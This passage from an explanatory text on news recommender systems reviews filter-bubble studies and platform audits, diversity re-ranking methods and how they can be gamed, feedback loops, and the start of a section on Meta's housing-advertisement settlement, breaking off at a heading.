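The last two rows show how likely users were to see or click an opposing article compared with an agreeing one. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than algorithms did. The table supports this for conservatives, but for liberals, ranking reduced exposure slightly more than clicking choices did. Liberals' friends had a far larger effect than either, since the news they shared contained only about half as much opposing content as news from random users.

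The study drew heavy criticism within hours. In the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan objected that ranking and choice shouldn't be treated as competing causes, because users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered. He compared the study to asking whether smoking or coal mining is more dangerous when the subjects are coal miners who smoke. Fortune (2015) likewise reported that the two effects add up and that the filter magnifies a human tendency. This objection doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it means a small loss from ranking can't excuse the platform, because both losses affect the same reader.

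Critics also attacked the sample. Sandvig calculated that it covered about 4% of Facebook users, because only 9% stated their politics and fewer than half of those did so in a form the researchers could interpret. Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?*, complained that the journal gave this so little prominence. The Facebook researchers replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that the sample was 25% of active US adults on the site, but accepted that it did not represent the public. They also reported that people with a weaker stated leaning had more opposing content at every stage, so the study probably overstates how one-sided the typical user's news was.

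In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, accepted the further criticism that the emphasis on individual choice had ignored Facebook's friend recommendations, which help determine what is available to users. The news app's suggested list of publishers poses the same problem.

### Websites or articles

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), by González-Bailón and colleagues, repeated the exercise for the 2020 election on a much larger scale, using aggregated data on 208 million US users. They measured segregation from 0, where liberals and conservatives see the same sources, to 1, where they have no sources in common. They reported that segregation was higher in the news users were shown than in the news available to them, and higher still in the news they engaged with.

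Messing objected in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023) that ranking increased segregation only when the researchers counted whole websites. When they counted individual web pages, segregation was higher overall, but ranking made no meaningful difference to it. Suppose 100 conservatives watch one YouTube video and 100 liberals watch another. Counting by website would show identical habits, because everyone went to YouTube, while counting by video would show no overlap. A website count can therefore make the available news look more mixed than it is, so that ranking appears to cause the segregation.

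González-Bailón and David Lazer replied in the same exchange that the average hides opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in news shared by users and by pages, which are the public profiles of organisations and public figures, but greatly reduced it in news from Facebook groups. Messing has the better case on whether ranking segregated users overall, but González-Bailón and Lazer are right that "no overall effect" doesn't mean the algorithm was neutral. Engineers at the news app would need to check each source of articles separately, because a fault in one could offset a fault in another.

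### Searching for news

On a search engine, the user also influences the results by typing a query. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022, final version 2023), Robertson, Green and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens. This method, called data donation, lets researchers record what real people saw without needing the platform's help. They collected 105,327 pages of results from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 from 459 people in 2020.

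One study scored news sites from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to 1 (shared only by Republicans), then compared the average strong Republican with the average strong Democrat.

| Gap between strong partisans | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap was smallest in the results Google showed and largest in what people visited overall. Differences in demographics and in what people searched for explained much of the small gap in the results. Robertson and colleagues concluded that users' own choices, more than Google's ranking, led them to partisan news.

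Messing's objection to website scores also applies here. The extension worked only on desktop computers and saved only the first page of results. More basically, the study did not measure what was available. It shows that Google gave the two sides similar news, but a search engine could do that and still leave out much of what either side had to say.

*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) offers some further evidence that search doesn't narrow audiences. News sites drew a more politically mixed audience through Google than through other routes. The variance of visitors' political positions on a scale from 0 to 10 was 3.59 for Google visits and 2.92 for the rest. This doesn't prove that Google caused the mixing, because people who search may want different things from people who go straight to a favourite site.

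### Accounts that imitate people

Researchers without access to a platform's logs often use automated accounts (sock puppets) that browse according to a script, and record the recommendations these accounts receive. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), for example, automated browsers with no history opened YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign and followed four videos through autoplay. This shows what YouTube offers a passive newcomer, but someone with years of viewing history may get quite different recommendations.

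In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) pointed out that when an automated account follows YouTube's recommendations and ends up with partisan videos, the recommender has made things worse only if a similar person would otherwise have watched less partisan ones. Researchers can't settle this from records of what real people watched either, because the records don't show what those people would have watched without the recommendations.

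Their solution was to give several accounts the same past. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users from a US panel and had four accounts watch the first 60 videos of each history. One account then continued with the real user's next 60 videos. The others ignored the user and followed a rule, such as always playing the top recommendation in the sidebar or picking a random video from the homepage. The researchers defined the user's preference as

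$$\text{preference}=y_{\text{user}}-y_{\text{rule}}$$

where $y$ is the partisanship of the videos watched. A positive number means that the real user watched more partisan videos than an identical account that left the choice to YouTube.

The difference was positive for all three rules. It was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for heavy viewers of far-right channels. In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations largely disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

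This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommender was pulling typical users towards extremes in 2021 and 2022. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, since YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019. The comparison also can't remove the effect of the feedback loop between users and the recommender, so the formula's measure of preference may include tastes that YouTube helped to form.

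### Recent audits of Twitter and TikTok

In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) compared the algorithmically ranked and chronological feeds of 18 automated Twitter accounts during the US elections of November 2022, before the platform became X. They collected 90,544 posts and scored each post's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The ranked feed was 0.12 further right than the chronological one. Following a mostly right-leaning network instead of a mostly left-leaning one moved the score by 1.54, about thirteen times as much.

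The accounts never liked or posted anything, so the study measures what the ranking does before it learns from a user's reactions. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara audited X during the 2024 election. Duskin and colleagues report that they also found a large network effect and a lean to the right for accounts that followed nobody.

TikTok is harder to divide into stages because its main feed consists almost entirely of its own recommendations, played one after another, so almost any video is available and there is often no click to count. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) had automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia watch up to 400 videos favouring one party, then recorded what TikTok recommended over the next six days. Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5% more content from their own side than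 accounts trained on Democratic videos did. Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the other side than Republican accounts did, most of it attacks on Democrats.

The preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) couldn't determine what caused the skew. The researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would recommend if it only followed signals such as likes, comments and follower counts, and the real skew was larger than the models predicted. But they never saw the full supply of videos. If TikTok had three Republican videos for every two Democratic ones, a system that applied the same rule to both sides could still give Republican accounts more of the content they watched than it gave Democratic accounts. Detection of automated accounts also limits such studies. Only 323 of the 567 runs met the researchers'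 conditions, and tighter detection ended the collection early.

A later audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), found a tilt in the opposite direction. The researchers ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. On US politics, the recommendations drifted towards left-leaning videos. On climate change and vaccines, TikTok tended to steer accounts to neutral content. The researchers suggest that events in the US may explain the political drift.

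The accounts also behaved differently in the two audits. In the 2024 study they watched whatever TikTok recommended, while those of Pecher and colleagues used a language model to pick videos that matched their assigned views, then watched, liked and saved them. The change in direction could therefore come from TikTok, the news or the accounts' behaviour. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) suggests that behaviour matters a lot, because TikTok did not learn an account's leaning in its pilot when the account only watched political videos passively. Auditors should check that the platform has learned an account's leaning before interpreting its feed, and should treat the result as a finding about one period.

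### Amplified compared with what

Claims that an algorithm "amplifies" something depend on what the feed would otherwise contain. In the Twitter data, the ranked feed for accounts with left-leaning networks was further right than the chronological feed, which suggests amplification of the right relative to that baseline, but it did not differ detectably from the average leaning of the accounts they followed. The chronological feed leaned further left than that average. One likely reason is that people who post more often take up more of a chronological feed.

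A chronological feed is therefore not neutral, but it is a useful baseline because platforms can offer it. The network is not neutral either if the platform helped to build it. In earlier work on the same elections, Duskin and colleagues found that networks built from Twitter's follow suggestions were less politically uniform than networks built from friends' reposts. In that case, counting the suggestions as part of the algorithm would make the algorithm look better.

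The denominator can also reverse a finding. Duskin and colleagues counted links to unreliable websites in the feeds of accounts with left-leaning networks:

| | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable links as a share of all posts | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Unreliable links as a share of all links | 9.0% | 3.8% |

The algorithm more than doubled the share of links that were unreliable, but it also removed most of the unreliable links, because the ranked feed contained far fewer links of any kind. The share of posts containing an unreliable link is more relevant to how often a user meets one, while the share of links is more relevant to how the ranking treats one website compared with another. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), another study of Twitter, takes a more modest approach and describes what users saw, without making a strict causal claim about what the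 algorithm added to their preferences.

### Why clicks don't reveal preferences

Stage counts attribute the difference between articles shown and articles clicked to the reader's choice, although clicks also depend on an article's position and what appears beside it. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, November 2026) measured these influences together. The researchers asked 370 people in the US to pick one of ten articles on each of four topics, which gave 1,480 choices. The articles ranged from far left to far right. The researchers randomised the order of the articles and, for 204 of the participants, also displayed randomly assigned numbers of likes and shares.

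They modelled the probability that user $u$ clicks article $n$ as

$$P(n\mid u)=\frac{e^{U(u,n)}}{\sum_m e^{U(u,m)}},\qquad U(u,n)=\alpha_{s_u,s_n}+\beta\,(10-r_n)+\gamma\ln e_n$$

Here $\alpha$ is the appeal of the article's political stance $s_n$ to someone with stance $s_u$, $r_n$ is the article's rank and $e_n$ is its displayed engagement, such as its number of likes. The last term drops out when the page hides the counts. A larger $\beta$ means rank matters more, and a larger $\gamma$ means displayed engagement matters more.

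In the group that saw like counts, articles at the top got 17.8% of the clicks and those at the bottom got 7.8%. Articles with the most likes got 21%, and those with the fewest got 7.2%. The number of likes predicted clicks better than either stance or position did on its own, but the model that combined all three was best. On immigration, adding stance did not significantly improve the model.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of likes on an ordinary page. The researchers widened the differences between the counts to make them easier to notice, and participants had to choose something even if nothing interested them. The participants who saw no counts took part six months before the others, so the study can't establish what happens when a platform starts displaying likes. But the researchers assigned positions and counts to articles at random, so the study does show that both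 affect clicks.

This can distort the stage counts. Suppose a page has ten articles, with the three opposing ones at the bottom, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The top article is then about 2.5 times as likely to get a click as the bottom one, close to the ratio in the experiment. A reader with no political preference would give the three opposing articles only 20% of his clicks. The stage count would record the fall from 30% shown to 20% clicked as the reader's choice, although the order of the page caused all of it.

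Bakshy and colleagues adjusted their click results for each article's position, but many simple reports based on platform logs don't. Engineers can reduce the resulting error by weighting each article by the attention its position gets, as in the exposure measures for publishers. Likes are harder to correct, because articles ranked high yesterday have had more chances to collect them.

Counting clicks can also give the system too much credit or blame. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. She might have searched for a hat anyway, so the recommender did not necessarily cause her visit to the hat's page. Similarly, a reader who clicks on a recommended column by a favourite writer might have looked for it anyway.

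Even a freely chosen click is hard to interpret. People can learn an article's argument from the summary without opening it. The political scientist Diana Mutz, whom Sandvig quotes in a comment under his post, pointed out that people who are very interested in politics also read the other side to mock it or argue against it better.

### Separating the reader from the ranking

No single design answers every version of the question. Each of these can isolate one influence:

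| Design | What it can isolate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random order for some readers | The effect of position on clicks | Those readers get a worse page |
| Ranked and unranked feeds for one account | The effect of ranking on what the account sees | The unranked feed is not neutral |
| Paired accounts with the same history | The effect of following recommendations | Automated accounts are not people |
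| Data donation | What real people saw and what they chose | Volunteers may be unusual |

The engineers at the news app have an advantage over outside researchers because they can randomise the page and already have the logs. They could shuffle the same articles on the page for a small sample of readers with similar habits. Suppose, again for illustration, that opposing-view articles still make up 27% of what these readers see but now get 25% of their clicks instead of 20%. Then 5 of the 7 points that the owners had blamed on the reader would come from the order of the page, and only 2 from his preferences. With the 3 points that ranking had already removed, the app would account for 8 of the 10 points lost after the available stage.

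A short experiment can't undo habits that readers formed over years of ranked pages, so even the last 2 points may not be entirely due to their own choices. To find out what caused the 15-point loss before ranking, the engineers would have to randomise which publishers the app suggests to new readers. If most of that loss comes from the suggestions, changing them could do more for the reader than any change to the ranking.

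## Building a measure into the ranking, and how that goes wrong

So far the engineers have used their measures to check the app. To make it meet the owners' four claims, they have to build the measures into the software, and each measure then becomes a target. They can do this when they train the models, when the software orders the finished page, or when it gathers the candidate items.

### Three places to act

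Training adjusts a model until it does well on some objective, and engineers can put diversity into that objective. Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Performative Recommendation*, use

$$\text{Objective}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{u=1}^{m}\big[\text{NDCG}(u)+\lambda\,\text{ILD}(u)\big]$$

where $m$ is the number of users, NDCG is the accuracy score for a user's list and ILD is the average distance between the items in it. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the model may give up for variety. Eilat and Rosenfeld choose it indirectly. They fix a level of accuracy, such as an NDCG of 0.9, and look for the most diverse model that reaches it. Owners can discuss a limit like that more easily than a bare value of $\lambda$. The main practical drawback is that the engineers have to retrain the model whenever the owners change their minds.

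Re-ranking changes the order of the scored list without changing the models. One way is to set quotas for each prefix of the list. For claim 4, the quotas could be at least one article against the reader's side in the first five places, two in the first ten, three in the first 15 and four in all 20. The software fills the page from the top with the highest-scoring articles. When the next choice would break a quota, it takes the highest-scoring article against the reader's side instead. The other common way is a trade-off score, which lowers an article's relevance if it resembles articles already on the page. Quotas, unlike trade-off scores, guarantee a minimum number of opposing articles, even when the only ones available are bad.

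Neither can add an article that never reached the ranking stage. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a lightweight model first selects about 700 posts for each user, and the system then scores about 500. If none of the news app's candidate articles argues against the reader's side, the engineers have to change how the app gathers candidates.

The recommender by Li and colleagues starts with articles that similar readers have opened and searches for 20 that meet all the quotas at once. If it can't find them, it searches articles opened by less similar readers. If that fails too, it makes a shorter list with the same proportions and fills the remaining places at random. Two of the three re-ranking methods in the same test met the party quotas just as well. But the test drew on a pool of more than 4,400 articles, so it doesn't show how re-ranking would perform with a few hundred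 candidates.

Claim 1, on small publishers, is harder to build in because it depends on everyone's pages together. Antikacioglu and Ravi (2018), in *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity*, let the designer set a target $a_j$ for how many times the system should recommend each item $j$. Their method then minimises

$$\sum_j |n_j-a_j|$$

where $n_j$ is the actual number of recommendations. If three articles each have a target of two and the app shows them three, three and zero times, the total is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. (These numbers are illustrative.) Every user still gets a full list from their own best candidates, and among the arrangements with the lowest total, the method picks the one with the highest predicted ratings. Mathematically this is the same problem as shipping goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest cost, for which fast methods exist.

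### One constant can decide the matter

The classic trade-off score is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed for search results. After the first item, the software gives each remaining item $i$ the score

$$\text{MMR}(i)=\lambda\,\text{rel}(i)-(1-\lambda)\max_{j\in S}\text{sim}(i,j)$$

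where $S$ is the set of items already chosen. It adds the item with the highest score and repeats the calculation. With $\lambda=1$ only relevance counts, and with $\lambda=0$ only variety does.

Suppose a page opens with a column in favour of a tax bill. One candidate for second place is a near-duplicate, with a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity to the first column of 0.95. The other argues against the bill, with a relevance of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.20.

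| $\lambda$ | Near-duplicate | Different view | Second place goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.41 | 0.04 | Different view |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.36 | Different view |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.44 | Near-duplicate |

The case against the bill is 0.25 less relevant but 0.75 less similar, so it takes second place when $0.25\lambda<0.75(1-\lambda)$, that is, when $\lambda$ is below 0.75. An engineer who sets $\lambda$ to 0.8 instead of 0.7 therefore keeps the case against the bill out of second place, probably without knowing it.

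Carbonell and Goldstein wanted users to set $\lambda$ themselves. They suggested starting at about 0.3 to survey a subject, then moving to about 0.7 to concentrate on the most important part. In a pilot with five students, four chose MMR over ordinary ranking for a search task. The sample is tiny, and the result offers little guidance for a news app that fixes one value of $\lambda$ for all its readers.

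The engineers can't copy a value of $\lambda$ from another system either, because it depends on the scale of the scores. If the app's relevance scores were ten times smaller, as click probabilities might be, the two columns would score 0.085 and 0.060. The column with the different view would then rank higher for any $\lambda$ below about 0.97. The result also depends on how the software measures similarity. Columns for and against the same bill share most of their vocabulary, so a measure based on words could make the software replace the opposing column with a recipe.

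Multiplying instead of subtracting avoids the problem of scale. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a rule that compares each possible notification with those the user recently received:

$$\text{Score}(c)=R(c)\prod_i\big(1-w_i\,p_i(c)\big)$$

Here $R(c)$ is the relevance of notification $c$. For each dimension $i$, such as author or type of content, $p_i$ is 1 if the notification is too similar to a recent one and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the size of the penalty. With illustrative penalties of 0.2 for the same author and 0.2 for the same topic, a near-duplicate with a relevance of 0.85 drops to 0.54 and ranks below a different item at 0.60. With only one penalty, it scores 0.68 and ranks above that item. Dividing all relevance scores by ten would change neither result, but someone still has to choose every weight and similarity threshold.

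X's code contains a simpler rule of this kind. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, from the newsletter codepointer, describes how the January 2026 version lowers the score of each further post by the same author, down to a minimum. The next step multiplies the score of every post from an account the user doesn't follow by a factor such as 0.7. An auditor who found only the first step, which makes the feed more varied, could easily get the wrong impression, because the second makes it harder for posts from unfamiliar accounts to appear.

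### Whether variety has to cost accuracy

*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) argues that the apparent conflict between accuracy and variety in a trade-off score comes partly from how researchers measure accuracy. The usual measures add up the successes across the whole list, but people use only a few of the items they see.

They take an example from the Netflix researcher Harald Steck, in which a viewer watches romances 70% of the time and action films 30% of the time. Each romance is more likely to suit the viewer than any action film, so the list with the highest expected total value contains only romances. But a viewer who watches one film in an evening needs only one good suggestion. If the values of films in the right genre follow an exponential distribution, the expected value of the best film on a long list with $a$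 romances and $b$ action films is roughly proportional to

$$0.7\log a+0.3\log b$$

The score is highest when 70% of the films are romances and 30% are action films, even though variety isn't an explicit goal. It uses a logarithm because the twentieth romance adds much less than the third.

A simpler version with made-up numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the viewer would enjoy half the films in whichever genre they want that evening and none in the other. The app shows ten films.

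| Page | Average number of films the viewer would enjoy | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten romances | 3.5 | 70% |
| Six romances, four action films | 2.7 | 97% |

By the usual standard the mixed page is 23% less accurate, yet the viewer is far more likely to find something to watch.

The model can even recommend the most items from the category people want least often. Peng and colleagues compare this to a supermarket, which sells more milk than ice cream but gives ice cream more space. Most people who want milk will accept almost any milk, but they are fussy about ice cream, so the shop needs to stock many kinds. A news app might similarly need more opinion columns than weather reports, even if more people come for the weather.

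The size of a trade-off between accuracy and diversity may therefore depend on how accuracy is measured. In *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) found a clear trade-off when they diversified lists of 50 films. They measured accuracy by NDCG, which adds up successes over all 50 places but gives lower places less weight. Some of the loss in accuracy might disappear if they counted only whether each user got one good film.

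Old click data also make it hard to measure a new ranking's accuracy. In the Danish data that Li and colleagues used, a reader on a typical visit chose among 11 articles, while the recommenders chose from thousands. Nobody knows whether a reader would have clicked on an article that the newspaper didn't show, so the researchers reported no accuracy scores for their diversified lists. Counting every such article as a failure would make almost any new ranking look inaccurate.

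Meta reports that its notification rule reduced the number of notifications and raised the click-through rate, but this doesn't show that the rule added variety without losing clicks. The click-through rate is clicks divided by notifications, so a rule that stops the notifications people are least likely to click will raise it even if total clicks fall, and Meta gives no figures for either.

Peng and colleagues say that limited consumption explains only part of the conflict. Their model assumes that a user wants exactly one type of item at a time, and most of their results are for very long lists. The model also gives less variety when a few items are worth far more than the rest, because another item of the favourite type might then be exceptional. For the news app, the more important limit is that the model recommends only what the user might want, so a reader who would never choose a column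 from the other side gets none. If the owners want claim 4 to hold for that reader too, they should expect to lose some clicks and be ready to justify the loss.

### What goes wrong when software optimises the measure

Maximising the average distance between articles picks out the extremes. If four articles have the positions −1, −0.2, 0.1 and 1 on a scale from left to right, the most distant pair is −1 and 1. A longer page makes things worse, because two copies of each extreme score higher than four different positions:

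| Positions on the page | Average distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0 |
| −1, −0.2, 0.1, 1 | 1.05 | 0.3 |

In Ohsaka and Togashi's test on 1,000 random points in an ellipse, an algorithm that maximised the average distance between the chosen points took them from the two ends and never from the middle. On film and shopping data, it chose many items that were nearly or exactly alike. The smallest distance between items in its lists was only 15% to 42% of what a second algorithm achieved by maximising the smallest distance directly. The second algorithm lost much less, as its lists still had 94% to 98% of the average distance that the first achieved.

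On the news app, the symptom would be a rising diversity score on pages with nothing between the far left and the far right. The smallest distance between any two articles is a good check for short lists, but it fails for long ones because it drops to zero as soon as two articles have the same label. This is bound to happen on a page of 20 articles with five possible positions. For long lists, the engineers should count the articles in each position. Ohsaka and Togashi also propose a compromise, replacing each distance $d$ with $\sqrt{2-2e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}}$, which levels off as $d$ grows, so very large distances add little extra to the score. With $\sigma=0.5$, the page with four different positions scores 1.20 and the page with two copies of each extreme scores 0.94.

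Catalogue coverage is even easier to inflate. Antikacioglu and Ravi point out that it counts an item recommended once the same as one recommended thousands of times. For example, a hypothetical app with 1,000 readers and 1,019 articles that shows everyone the same 20 has a coverage of 2%. If its engineers replace the last article on each page with one that no other reader gets, coverage jumps to 100%, although 19 of the 20 articles on each page are still the same for everyone. The Gini index of impressions falls only from 0.98 to 0.93, which shows that most impressions still go to a few articles.

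Quotas lead to the same kind of minimal compliance, because a ranker optimized for clicks will usually fill them at the bottom of the page. If the four opposing articles on a page of 20 occupy the last four places, they make up 20% of the articles but get 13% of the exposure with the usual logarithmic weights. Prefix quotas help only a little if the ranker always puts each opposing article in the last permitted place. At ranks 5, 10, 15 and 20, the four articles get 16% of the exposure. Engineers can detect this problem by comparing the share of places with the share of exposure, and can remove the gap by setting the quota in exposure.

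Exposure won't reveal token items, such as the match reports that met the owners' original target, so someone has to read a sample of the articles that filled the quota. The engineers should also record how often the software ran out of suitable articles and used a fallback, like the random articles in the system by Li and colleagues. If that happens on a third of pages, the problem is a shortage of suitable articles.

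Label errors do more harm once a ranker optimises for the labels. Say the app has 100 articles labelled "opposing", of which ten agree with the reader. The error rate is only 10%, but the ranker picks the four articles with the best chance of a click, and a reader who prefers his own side is most likely to click on the ten mislabelled ones. All four could be wrong even if the ranking code works correctly. These numbers are illustrative, but the same thing can happen whenever mislabelled articles count towards a quota and also attract clicks. An accuracy figure for the whole catalogue would hide the problem, so people need to check the labels of the articles that readers were shown. Meta (2020) called variety of content the hardest kind of variety to maintain on Instagram and said that it depends first on a high-quality system for understanding content. By contrast, software can check whether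 two posts have the same author without interpreting their content.

Even a well-placed and correctly labelled article may go unread. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, showed 432 US participants lists of ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions, in random order. People at either extreme chose an article from their own position about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and people in the centre about twice as often. Claim 4 counts articles shown, so it would pass even if readers skipped every opposing article. To check whether people read the added articles, the engineers can compare their clicks and reading time with those of other articles in the same places in the ranking. They should also count how many readers opened at least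 one, because a few readers can account for most of the clicks.

Finally, a system can improve on the measure it targets and get worse on another. Li and colleagues re-ranked the output of three neural recommenders to meet targets for party mentions and sentiment. For one, LSTUR, the average distance between articles by party rose from 0.34 to about 0.79, while the distance by topic hardly changed. The divergence for alternative voices rose from about 0.06 to between 0.09 and 0.12 across the three recommenders, and an editor would want to know before launch whether this meant minorities had gained or lost.

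Fairness targets can also be met in unhelpful ways, such as closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, or raising impressions by showing an item to the same few people more often. The usual protection is a guardrail measure, a second measure that must not get worse while the software improves the first. The system's owners should choose their guardrails before they see any results, because afterwards they can always find some measure that improved.

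### Feedback from readers

The failures described so far can appear on the first day, but others develop as the system learns from how readers respond to the new pages. If a reader ignores the opposing articles, the model gives those articles lower scores, and the re-ranking step has to move them further up each month to meet the same quota.

In a second experiment, D'Ignazi and colleagues measured how such a loop can build up. They had 1,534 people each click on one article in a list of ten, then report whether they would like or share it. Every click moved the article up the list for later participants. In the neutral version, all clicks counted equally and everyone shared one ranking. In the other version, a click followed by a like or share counted 101 times as much as a click alone, and left, centre and right participants had separate rankings.

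Clicks on extreme articles from people's own side were about 20% higher in the second version, mostly replacing clicks on centrist news. This is probably because people with extreme views react more. In the first experiment, they liked or shared about half of what they opened, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else. A system that rewards reactions therefore gives their choices more weight and moves the articles they like up for moderates on the same side. Centrist articles fell from an average rank of 2.4 in the neutral version to 5.5 in the ranking for right-leaning participants, below far-right articles at 3.2.

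The experiment shows that this loop can arise within about 250 interactions per list, but it doesn't show how strong the loop is on a real platform. A weight of 101 is far larger than the ones X has published. The researchers also changed the reward and the personalisation together. Their simulations suggest that personalisation had the larger effect, but they didn't test that with people. The results varied by topic, with no significant rise in extreme choices on climate change and no rise in polarisation on gender.

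*Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model in which giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. If the news app has a bonus for likes, removing it might therefore help more than a bigger quota. The engineers can look for a feedback loop by tracking the scores of opposing articles before re-ranking. If those scores keep falling while the finished page stays balanced, the underlying ranking is getting worse and the quota is hiding it.

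Readers also change whom they follow. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) simulated 500 users who each followed about 15 others. Users moved their opinions towards posts that were already close to their own, and sometimes unfollowed an account they disagreed with and followed one the system recommended instead. When the system recommended posts with similar opinions, the network split into like-minded groups before opinions moved apart. When it recommended accounts with shared connections, opinions typically moved apart first.

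The simulation assumes how people respond instead of measuring it, so it can't show that real networks develop this way. It does suggest that the right remedy depends on timing. More varied posts may help early on, but once users have sorted themselves into groups, Zhao and colleagues recommend changing the connections between them. Engineers who track only readers' opinions could miss the early stage, so they should also track how many publishers from the other side each reader still follows, particularly if the app takes most of its candidates from the publishers a reader follows.

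### How publishers respond

Publishers also adapt to the ranking, which changes what is available to every reader. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking by engagement rewards some messages, and that people who post learn from this what spreads. Debates about whether a feed changes its readers' beliefs leave out this effect.

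*From Likes to Trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reviews evidence on how this learning happens. Users learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when inaccurate, and with repetition, sharing them can become a habit. If so, a platform that changes its ranking shouldn't expect users to change what they post straight away.

Eilat and Rosenfeld apply a similar idea to diversity. They object that re-ranking varies what the system presents without making the available content any more varied. In their model, a creator can change an item from $x$ to $x'$ and chooses the version that maximises

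$$s(x')-\alpha\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$$

where $s$ is the average score the system gives the item across its potential audience and $\alpha$ is how costly it is to change. If the system gives high scores to the same kind of item everywhere, creators all move towards it and the catalogue becomes more uniform. Eilat and Rosenfeld therefore train the system to predict how creators will respond and apply the diversity term to the items it expects them to produce. It can then learn scores that draw different creators in different directions.

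This worked in their simulations, including one based on restaurants from the review site Yelp. But the simulated creators knew how the system scored them and always made the best response. Real publishers have to guess how they are scored, and some care about more than their score.

Publishers' response also depends on what the app rewards. If it reserves places for rare positions, publishers have a reason to print more of them, including positions that hardly anyone holds. If it reserves places for publishers with fewer than ten journalists, a large newspaper group could split off a small local title to qualify. The app's owners would see the first response in the positions new articles take, and the second in a sudden increase in new small publishers.

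An ordinary experiment would miss both. If the engineers give half the readers the new ranking and half the old one, all the readers still draw on the same catalogue, so any change in what publishers produce affects both halves equally. To detect it, the engineers would have to apply the new rule to some publishers and not others, then compare what the two groups publish over several months. That would be unfair to one of the groups while it lasted, and publishers in the second group might copy the first, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

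## How a fairness target worked in Meta's housing advertisements

From 2023, Meta had to build a fairness measure into its live ranking of housing advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, and meet a numerical target for that measure under the supervision of a US federal court. The target concerned who saw each advertisement, so it addressed fairness to users, who could miss the chance of a home if the software never showed them the advertisement.

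### From complaint to settlement

The case began in August 2018 with a complaint to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development that Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) was breaking the Fair Housing Act. The Act bans housing discrimination based on race, sex and several other characteristics. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta and settled the same day. The department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* calls the lawsuit its first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Act.

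In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing, and no court decided whether it had broken the law. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed at the time, according to the case summary in the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* That sum is trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the settlement's value depended almost entirely on the changes to the software.

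The lawsuit covered both targeting, which is the advertiser's choice of who may see an advertisement, and delivery, which is the platform's choice of which of those people see it. A landlord can target everyone in a city and still reach mostly white users if the software predicts that white users are more likely to click. The Justice Department alleged that Meta's predictions relied partly on information related to users' race and sex. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect how advertisements reach different groups, even when advertisers can't target by gender, age or postcode.

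Meta agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a targeting tool that found users who resembled their existing customers. It also agreed to change how it delivered advertisements by developing a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the audience that saw an advertisement more similar to the audience that was eligible to see it.

The settlement did not specify how much closer. Meta and the department had until December 2022 to agree on a number, or the agreement would lapse. Until then, they met every month to discuss how the new system was performing. After a short extension, they gave the court their targets on 9 January 2023, which kept the settlement in force until 27 June 2026. This procedure meant that nobody had to promise something impossible, but it also made it likely that the targets would reflect what Meta's software could do rather than how much inequality people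 looking for a home should have to accept.

### The formula and the targets

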